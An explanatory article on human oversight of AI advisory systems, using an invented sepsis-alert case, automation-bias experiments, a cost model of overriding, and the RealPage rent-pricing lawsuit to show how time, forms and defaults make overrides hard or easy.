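# Human oversight of AI recommendations: keeping the power to override easy to use and visible

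## How an advisory system works and where a person can refuse

An advisory system is software that recommends an action and leaves a person, called the operator, to accept or reject it. Hospitals use them to warn that a patient may be deteriorating, welfare agencies to flag claims for review, and property managers to screen applicants. An override is the operator's decision to reject the recommendation or replace it with another action.

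Much of the case for using advisory systems in serious decisions depends on the override. If a nurse or a caseworker can always say no, a wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody agrees to it, and laws on AI oversight are based on the same idea. In practice, operators can have little real power to refuse, because they may have only half a minute to decide, no view of the data, or a manager who counts refusals. People also tend to give automated output more weight than the evidence justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. The case below is invented but based on real systems, and it follows one recommendation from the data to the record.

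### From the data to the screen

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which inflammation throughout the body damages the organs. It is often fatal and treatment is urgent, so many hospitals run software that looks for early signs of it.

A 58-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with a severe asthma attack. The ambulance crew has given her repeated doses of salbutamol, a drug that opens the airways, and recorded them on a paper sheet. Her heart is racing, she is breathing fast, and a blood test shows raised lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. These signs fit sepsis, but they also fit asthma treated with a lot of salbutamol, which speeds up the heart and can raise lactate by itself. The electronic record holds her vital signs and blood test result, but the salbutamol doses are on the paper sheet, in a tray by the door.

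COMPOSER, a sepsis model, turns a patient's record into a risk score and sends alerts to nurses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied it in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version, which computes the score every hour from admission onward and notifies the nurse if it is above 0.75. Scores nearer to 0.50 were often false alarms, so when a score falls between 0.50 and 0.75, a language model draws up a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The nurse then gets a notice only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

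At this stage the nurse needs some idea of what the score could not take into account. An emergency physician quoted in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." The nurse in the invented case knows about the salbutamol because he spoke to the ambulance crew, and the software has no access to that conversation.

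Inputs can also mislead in a less obvious way, when they reflect what staff already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system built into hospital record software. The model reportedly picked out high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect the staff's own suspicion. A nurse who treats such an alert as an independent second opinion counts the same evidence twice, and would need to know this to discount the alert.

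Some systems show the inputs behind their advice. TREWS, a sepsis system, lists the measurements behind each alert and stars the most important ones. A nurse could see from such a list that heart rate and lactate had driven the score, and he might have another explanation for both. But when Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at one American hospital that used TREWS, the clinicians saw little use for these features and did not think that understanding the logic of a particular alert would change their decision. They valued being able to check the alert against the patient in front of them. The developers therefore held each alert back until there was an indicator of organ dysfunction. A much earlier warning might be correct, but a nurse who sees nothing wrong at the bedside has little to test it against. The clinicians interviewed were a small group who liked the system, so their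 views may not apply at a hospital where staff dislike theirs.

### Decision, action and record

Suppose the screen now reads "Possible sepsis: start treatment", with a large "Start" button. The hospital's standing protocol allows the nurse to take blood cultures, begin fluids and give a first dose of antibiotics based on the alert.

A person needs time to refuse a recommendation. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a protocol in which a nurse completes a preliminary assessment within five minutes of an electronic alert, and core members of a response team reach the bedside within fifteen. Five minutes is enough for a nurse with one patient to fetch a sheet of paper and think, but it may not be enough for a nurse with six.

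The operator also needs authority. Every user of TREWS can see the whole page, but nurses have their own assessment section, and only clinicians with the power to order treatment can place orders through the page. Those clinicians may confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information comes in. A nurse who receives the alert contributes to the decision but is not, strictly speaking, the operator. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, determines who the operator is when it decides where to send the alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that Duke University Hospital chose the nurses of its rapid response team because experience with an earlier system had suggested that frontline staff, worn down by alerts, should not receive more.

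In the hypothetical hospital, the nurse can agree and start treatment alone with one click, but only a physician can dismiss the alert. The nurse is allowed to refuse, but he has to find a physician to do it.

If the nurse rejects the sepsis treatment, the woman is still ill and he needs a workable alternative, such as continuing the asthma treatment, repeating the lactate test in an hour and asking a physician to examine her in the meantime. The pause button in TREWS suits this situation better than a choice between "yes" and "no", because he believes that the alert is probably wrong and that the next blood test will help to settle it.

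He might also do nothing, perhaps because another patient has collapsed. The system then follows its default. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, which followed surgical patients, the system alerted the patient's nurse after a vital sign had been out of range for ten minutes. If nobody acknowledged the alert, the system reminded the nurse fifteen minutes later, and after thirty minutes without an answer it alerted the senior nurse in charge of the ward. The default there is escalation, so a nurse cannot refuse an alert by ignoring it.

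If the nurse presses "Start" and the woman does not have sepsis, he makes a commission error, which means he acts on wrong advice. She gets antibiotics and fluids she did not need, and her asthma may get less attention than it should. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An elderly man two beds away does have sepsis, but he takes a drug that slows his heart, so his score stays low and nobody examines him more closely. An override button cannot prevent this second error because the man's nurse has no recommendation to reject. Henry and colleagues report a sensitivity of 82% for TREWS, which means it missed about 18 of every 100 sepsis cases.

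The nurse can also be wrong to refuse. Chest infections set off asthma attacks, and the woman could have sepsis after all. Neither accepting every alert nor refusing every alert is safe, and the TREWS figures support this. Over two years in five hospitals, the system produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. These evaluations don't prove whether a patient had sepsis, but they show that clinicians routinely declined to confirm it.

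The last step is the record. The wearable-sensor system recorded when staff acknowledged an alert. The septic shock protocol requires a record of when the alarm arrived, when the nurse finished the assessment and when the nurse notified the physician. These entries show that people responded and how fast, but not whether anyone thought the alarm was mistaken. To record that, the nurse needs a place and a few seconds to write a note such as "salbutamol before arrival, repeating lactate at 15:00".

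### Acting on approval and acting unless vetoed

The usual way of classifying such arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning five functions ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to either the human or the computer, as Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*.

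At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what it tells the human afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

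Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, with the same advice and the same two buttons, but they differ in what happens if the human does nothing. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) analyses this difference for a weapon system that classifies objects as targets. At level 5, an attack on a classified target goes ahead only if the human authorises it, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human aborts it. In the model, the human has the same information and the same choice at both levels.

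If the nurse in the emergency department is called away for ten minutes, a level 5 alert leaves the antibiotics waiting for his approval. With a level 6 alert and a ten-minute window, the order has gone through by the time he returns, and the log may record that he raised no objection. He can refuse at level 5 by doing nothing, but at level 6 he has to notice the alert and object before a deadline he did not choose. If the alert is right, though, level 5 delays sepsis treatment by ten minutes, so it is not safer for every patient. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends prior approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, and supervision where a human may be too slow to approve each action.

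The same work uses the common labels for these arrangements. A human is in the loop when no action happens without that person's approval, on the loop when the system acts independently but the person receives updates and can guide it, and out of the loop when the system acts largely alone. These labels are often used more loosely. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, counts automated credit decisions as "on the loop" if humans can override them afterwards, when the applicant may already have a rejection letter. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the metaphor itself because it mixes an engineer's control loop with the everyday sense of keeping a colleague informed. A nurse who gets a copy of every sepsis order but can't stop any of them is "in the loop" only in the everyday sense. The strict definition, which requires a person's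 approval before anything happens, is more useful.

Even then, a person's approval can add little. Kaber and Endsley describe the role of a "passive information processor", who watches what another controller does and agrees or disagrees, and argue that people are badly suited to it. In their experiment, 30 university students cleared coloured boxes that moved across a display, under ten ways of dividing the work with a computer. When the computer generated the options, whether the student or the computer chose among them made no significant difference to performance. Clearing boxes is very different from nursing, and the lack of a significant difference in a group of 30 is weak evidence that there was none. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an approval step improves decisions just because a person performs it.

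One weakness of the scale is that it has a single dimension, so more automation always means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls this "mind-limiting" and proposes separate axes for automation and human control, aiming for high levels of both. The sepsis alert fits this model reasonably well. Software can score every patient every hour, far more often than a nurse could, and the nurse can keep full control over treatment, provided that a refusal takes effect.

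### What "costless" and "visible" mean

Designers and regulators can ask two things of an override: that it be costless and that it be visible. Both words need pinning down.

An override adds no burden if it takes the operator no more time or effort than accepting the recommendation and brings no more blame or penalty. For the nurse, the added burden is having to find a physician. The burden can also recur. The rule-based sepsis alert that TREWS replaced prompted one physician to reorder a lactate test every time he or she opened the chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

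Refusing a recommendation can take thought even when the system makes refusal easy. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts the ways users can intervene in an AI system into six levels of mental effort. Briefly suspending an alarm is near the bottom. At higher levels, users change thresholds or rules, or influence several processes at once while keeping the side effects in mind. Working out that salbutamol explains a lactate result takes effort that no screen design will remove. The test is whether the software and the workplace place further burdens on the person who disagrees. A deployer can pass it by making refusal easier or by asking for the same brief check before acceptance.

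Ignoring an alert is often the easiest way to refuse it, but making refusal easy is not enough. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 87% staff considered and rejected, and how many nobody read.

The option to override must be plainly visible on the screen, so that a nurse can disagree without searching through a menu, and its use must leave a record that others can learn from. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. A nurse who dismissed the alerts without telling anyone would have protected individual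 patients, but the hospital would not have learned of the problem. Records can also help staff learn when to take alerts seriously. Some of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed said they would be more ready to act on very early alerts if they had personally seen cases where someone dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. A hospital can find such cases only if it has stored the dismissal with the patient's outcome.

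The same record can harm the operator. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of research on staff attitudes, found that clinicians already tend to see the final responsibility for a decision as their own. If the nurse refuses the alert and the woman with asthma does have sepsis, the log shows who refused it and at what minute. If he treats her for sepsis she doesn't have, the log shows that he followed the protocol. Several of the clinicians in the TREWS interviews worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed. A nurse who expects that may press "Start" to avoid having an override on record. Taking names out of the log would ease the fear, but then nobody could go back to the nurse and ask what the ambulance crew had said.

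## Why people follow wrong advice

A nurse who fears blame has a reason to press "Start" even if he thinks the alert is wrong. But people also accept wrong advice even when nobody would punish them for refusing it and the evidence against it is on the same screen. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, often by giving people an automated aid and deliberately making it fail.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment with eighty students on a simulated flight, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. For half of them, a computer announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

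The session contained 100 events, and the computer failed to announce six of them. Students who had the computer missed those six events 41% of the time, while students who had only the instruments missed them 3% of the time. The computer also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed them 65% of the time. They made these omission and commission errors even though they knew the computer was fallible and had reliable instruments in front of them.

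The computer still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, and students without it to about 84. Removing it would have prevented most of the errors it caused, but the students would have made more mistakes in total.

### Four explanations

Accepting advice can take much less effort than checking it. Suppose a nurse checks twenty alerts against the patients' notes and finds them all correct. Checking starts to seem like wasted work, so he does it less often, and he accepts the twenty-first alert even though the notes contradict it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this explanation the cognitive-heuristic account, because the person uses the advice as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence.

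If this account is right, a more accurate system should make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), supports this. People made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The effort of correcting a mistake also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

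People may also believe that the system knows better than they do, which Jovchevski and colleagues call the overtrust account. In an experiment they cite, Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked people to predict how an automated aid would perform compared with a human assistant, and most expected the automated aid to do much better. The flight experiment gives this account mixed support. Students who thought that following the computer would make them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. But the students as a group underrated the computer, guessing that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Even people who know that a system sometimes makes mistakes may not check it when it does.

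Another cause is divided attention. In the flight simulator, the joystick task never stopped, so checking a gauge took attention away from it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A heavy workload cannot be the whole explanation, because Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer. The evidence on time pressure conflicts, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

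Finally, advice can change what the evidence seems to mean. If the nurse reads "Possible sepsis" before he examines the woman with asthma, her racing heart looks like confirmation, whereas he might have attributed it to the salbutamol if he had examined her first.

Experiments with pilots give this idea some support. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a message falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a 1998 study of such flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. These false memories were reported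 after the decision, so they don't prove that anyone misread the instruments at the time, but they do make an operator's own account of why he agreed less reliable.

The right remedy depends on why the person followed the wrong advice. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. Training is a favoured response, but it does not address every cause. If the nurse overlooked the paper sheet because he had six patients, he needs fewer patients, or the salbutamol doses in the electronic record, and telling him to trust the software less would not help much.

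### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the advice without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, the person knows about that evidence and follows the advice anyway. The nurse shows the weak form if he follows the software without ever picking up the paper sheet. He shows the strong form if he reads the sheet, concludes that salbutamol explains the lactate result, and still treats the woman for sepsis because he assumes the software knows better.

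The definition excludes some mistakes that look like automation bias from outside. A nurse may have had too much work to realistically check the alert, or he may have disbelieved it and followed it to protect his job.

Skitka tried to find out which form caused the commission errors. She gave 70 students an imaginary emergency in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures. The students mostly followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. A version about a car, with 69 other students, also found no overall preference. Students who were shown the contrary evidence used it, which suggests that many of those in the flight simulator had not looked at it. The comparison is imperfect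 because students in the imaginary emergency were given exact reliability figures and had no joystick to operate.

An experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), which Jovchevski and colleagues cite as an example of the weak form, supports the same conclusion. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs using simulated software. In simple cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The researchers attributed this partly to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

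The strong form is harder to demonstrate. Jovchevski and colleagues rely on a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times, so experts replaced a better answer with a worse one in about 7% of assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

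However, an expert who is unsure of an estimate can reasonably defer to a system with a good record, and the experiment did not control for the experts' confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is miscalibrated whenever people rely on a system more than its real ability justifies, regardless of their confidence. This reply is only partly convincing, because an expert looking at one sample cannot see the totals, and 38 losses against 29 gains is not far from even.

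A game in the same article is better evidence. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had participants predict from a stranger's past behaviour whether the stranger would cooperate, and then decide whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as from a human expert had no significant effect.

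Other experiments have found that the label makes little difference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises work by Gaube and colleagues, who used advice written by humans and labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. It is therefore unclear how much of automation bias is specific to automation. If Gaube's result is the more typical one, a mistaken senior colleague would mislead the nurse as easily as the software would.

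### Wrong advice to doctors and chatbot users

In the best-known medical experiment, which predates most clinical use of language models, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, that the first ten were all correct to establish its credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

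That is a very large effect, but the AI product did not exist, so the experiment shows only how people respond to advice they believe is automated. A real system would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. That could reduce the problem, because people would have fewer errors to follow, but it could also make each error harder to catch, for the reason Lyell and Coiera found.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers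 inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some of the gap may exist because the unmodified advice helped the first group. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

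*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 participants answered short reasoning puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. Some participants had no AI. Others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to be right on some questions and wrong on others, and they used it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised their confidence, even after errors.

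Kyle Orland's article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. This is compatible with accuracy falling by only 15 points, because people who would have got a puzzle wrong anyway lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer, and nobody had to consult the chatbot. The 15-point loss is the more useful figure for an operator in a hospital or a welfare office because it measures the harm compared with deciding alone.

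Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender". Puzzles differ from professional work, though, because a wrong answer harms nobody and the participants had no patient to examine. At least one trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers concluded that doctors were not directly adopting the model's assessments. But nobody had planted errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught them.

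### What experience, training and accountability change

Experience helps people resist wrong advice in some tasks. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced readers. Before the wrong advice, the groups were almost equal, at 82.3% and 79.7%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, found a stronger effect. Residents at the higher level of training had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias that those at the lower level had, although 20 people are too few for a precise estimate.

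Experts are more likely to notice that a suggestion looks wrong, but this helps only if they are paying attention. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A nurse with years of ward experience may recognise a bad sepsis alert but still not examine a patient for whom no alert came.

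The content of training matters too. In a second flight experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka compared three kinds of instruction. One group learned that they could check the computer's recommendations, and another that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, and only the third group did significantly better than the others. That group still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, and no training reduced omission errors. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each recommendation made a significant difference.

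Kahn and colleagues found that people with military training made commission errors less often. They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the others. These estimates adjust for knowledge of AI, trust in it and accuracy in practice rounds. They cannot establish that training caused the difference, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the researchers surveyed the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022. The physicians in the Qazi trial had trained specifically in judging AI output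 and still did worse with flawed advice. That trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the effect of the flawed advice.

The evidence that making people answer for their decisions stops them from following wrong advice is weak. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots feel more accountable to begin with. When Shaw and Nave rewarded each correct answer and gave immediate feedback, faulty advice still reduced accuracy.

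According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of Romeo and Conti's 2025 review in *AI & Society*, the designs that work best against automation bias get people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

### When people reject good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named one form of this algorithm aversion in 2015, when they found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it had outperformed human forecasters. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could modify them, even slightly. An operator who can change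 a recommendation may therefore be more willing to use the system than one who must accept or reject each recommendation whole. But operators won't necessarily make their changes in the right places.

Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

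In their experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them better at accepting right advice. Both percentages are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Anyone who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The public sample had 702 people with five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

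Their broader point is that reducing one error need not reduce the other, and that the same person can make both. This does not depend on those figures. Trust changes with experience, so someone who expected too much of a system may expect too little after seeing it fail. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites research by Lee and Moray (1992), who found that people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The nurse may reject a correct sepsis alert for an asthma patient because he knows asthma well and saw the software misread it last week. An hour later he may accept a wrong alert for a kidney patient because he knows little about kidney disease and has no time to check.

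Suppose a reviewer receives 100 alerts, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. He accepts 60 and overrides 40, so his override rate matches the system's error rate. But if 20 of the alerts he accepted were wrong, then 20 of those he overrode were right, and he has made 40 mistakes. He would have made the same number by accepting every alert without reading it.

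## How time, forms and defaults discourage overrides

Operators sometimes accept advice that they believe is wrong, because refusing it means filling in a form, finding a physician or arguing with a supervisor. These steps may take only a few minutes, but they take up the operator's own time, while most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on a patient, a tenant or a claimant. The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a little extra time or effort can affect the operator's choice.

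### When an override is worth its cost

Suppose the operator believes a recommendation is wrong with probability p. Following wrong advice does harm L1, and rejecting right advice does harm L0. The operator gives either harm a weight s, where s = 1 means he minds it as much as if it had happened to him and s = 0.1 means he minds it a tenth as much. Accepting puts a burden a on him, and overriding puts a burden c on him, which includes time, effort and any blame that follows.

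If he accepts, he can expect a total cost of a + s·p·L1. If he overrides, he can expect c + s·(1 − p)·L0. Overriding is the cheaper choice for him when

p > (s·L0 + c − a) / (s·(L0 + L1)).

Now let both harms be 100 and let accepting cost nothing. The right-hand side becomes 0.5 + c/(200·s), which gives these thresholds:

| Share of harm felt (s) | Cost of overriding (c) | He overrides if p is above |
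|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 (never) |

When overriding takes no time or effort, an operator rejects any advice he thinks is more likely wrong than right, even if he feels only a tenth of the harm. A burden of 20 units, measured on the same scale as the harm, barely changes this for an operator who feels all of the harm. With a burden of 5, an operator who feels a tenth of it overrides only if he thinks the advice is more than 75% likely to be wrong. At a burden of 10 he never overrides, because following advice he knew was wrong would bring him only 10 units of harm.

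Suppose a clinician thinks a recommendation has a 70% chance of being wrong. Accepting it exposes the patient to an expected harm of 70, and overriding it to an expected harm of 30. If he weights the patient's harm by s = 0.1, he feels these as 7 and 3. The override form adds a burden of 5, which brings overriding to 8, so he accepts the recommendation. The patient's expected harm is 40 higher than if he had overridden it.

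The threshold depends only on the difference between c and a. A hospital could therefore return the threshold to 0.5 by requiring as much effort to accept a recommendation as to override it, although every decision would then take longer.

The threshold for overriding can be high even when nothing is obstructing the operator. In the sepsis case, missing a real infection is usually worse than giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. If L0 is 300, L1 is 100 and overriding takes no extra time or effort, the threshold is 0.75, so a nurse who treats a patient despite thinking the alert is probably wrong may be making the best choice. With s = 0.1, time and effort equivalent to a loss of 5 would raise the threshold to 0.875.

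Clinicians at the bedside don't know p precisely, and the advice itself can change what an operator believes about the evidence. The model is therefore more useful for showing which choice an added burden encourages than for predicting how many people it will sway.

### Why a free override does not produce scrutiny

The operator can form a good estimate of p only by looking at the evidence, which also takes effort. Suppose he knows that a system is right 95% of the time, so he starts with p at 0.05. Suppose also that overriding takes no effort and that he feels a tenth of the 100 units of harm a wrong recommendation would cause. If he accepts without looking, he expects to feel 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 units of harm. Even a perfect check would spare him only that 0.5.

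If opening the patient's notes takes a clinician 1 unit of effort and he gains less than that from checking them, he will skip them, even though the check is worth 5 units to the patient. An effortless override button does not by itself produce scrutiny, because it is only useful to someone who has already found a reason to press it.

Adding a burden to overrides makes this worse. When accepting carries no burden and the operator would accept without checking, a perfect check is worth p·(s·L1 − c) to him, where c is the burden of an override. With the same numbers, the check is worth 0.25 if c is 5 and nothing if c is 10. So a form required only for refusals also gives the operator less reason to check the recommendation.

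More accurate software has a similar effect. If the system is right 99% of the time, a check is worth at most 0.1 to the operator, even when overriding takes no effort. This fits Lyell and Coiera's finding on highly accurate aids. A deployer that wants operators to check recommendations therefore has to make the check itself take less effort.

### RealPage's rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024, and ten states joined the amended complaint of January 2025 (Department of Justice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2025). The plaintiffs alleged that competing landlords shared confidential data through the software and used it to align their rents. Most of the case concerns that data, but the plaintiffs also described in unusual detail what happened to a property manager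 who disagreed with a price. The account below is theirs, and RealPage disputes it.

Each morning the software recommended a rent for every floor plan (a group of similar apartments). The property manager could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure. She could accept all the recommendations at once but could not reject them that way. Whenever she did not accept a recommendation, even just to keep the previous day's rent, she had to write "specific business commentary".

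RealPage told managers that preferring another price was not enough reason to override the recommended one. The reason had to be something the model could not account for, such as construction nearby or renovations in the building. This rule made sense for facts missing from the data, like the ambulance crew's paper sheet in the sepsis case. It left little room for a manager who thought the recommended price was wrong even though the model had the right facts.

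A manager with twelve floor plans may think that all twelve prices are too high. She can accept them all with one action, but if each written reason takes two minutes, refusing them all takes 24 minutes. According to the plaintiffs, managers had until 9:30 a.m. to review the day's prices, so if she started at 9:00, refusing them all would leave her six minutes to think about them.

Her reasons then went to a pricing advisor, who worked for RealPage or, at some landlords, was an in-house employee certified by RealPage. If the advisor disagreed, the dispute went to a regional manager, typically her supervisor. A request to lower a rent that the software recommended raising also went to her superior. One client complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

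An employer can have good reason to want a second opinion before its staff cut prices, because a discount is an easy way to fill an empty apartment and the landlord pays for it. At a client training session, a manager of pricing advisors called the arrangement a system of "checks and balances", and the client agreed that it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. But the check worked in only one direction, because a manager who accepted a mistaken increase did not have to write anything.

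In a public statement, RealPage said that its customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject" recommendations and that it never punishes them for declining. This could be true even if the plaintiffs' description is accurate, because RealPage's customer is the landlord's company, while the person writing the reasons for declining is usually one of that company's employees. The company can be free to refuse every price and still use a procedure that makes refusing tiresome for its staff.

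### Auto-accept

The software also had an auto-accept function, which by default approved recommended price changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. Landlords could change these limits or turn the function off. By itself, the weekly limit would let a rent rise by 36% in four weeks without anyone approving a price, although the plaintiffs did not allege that recommendations rose that fast.

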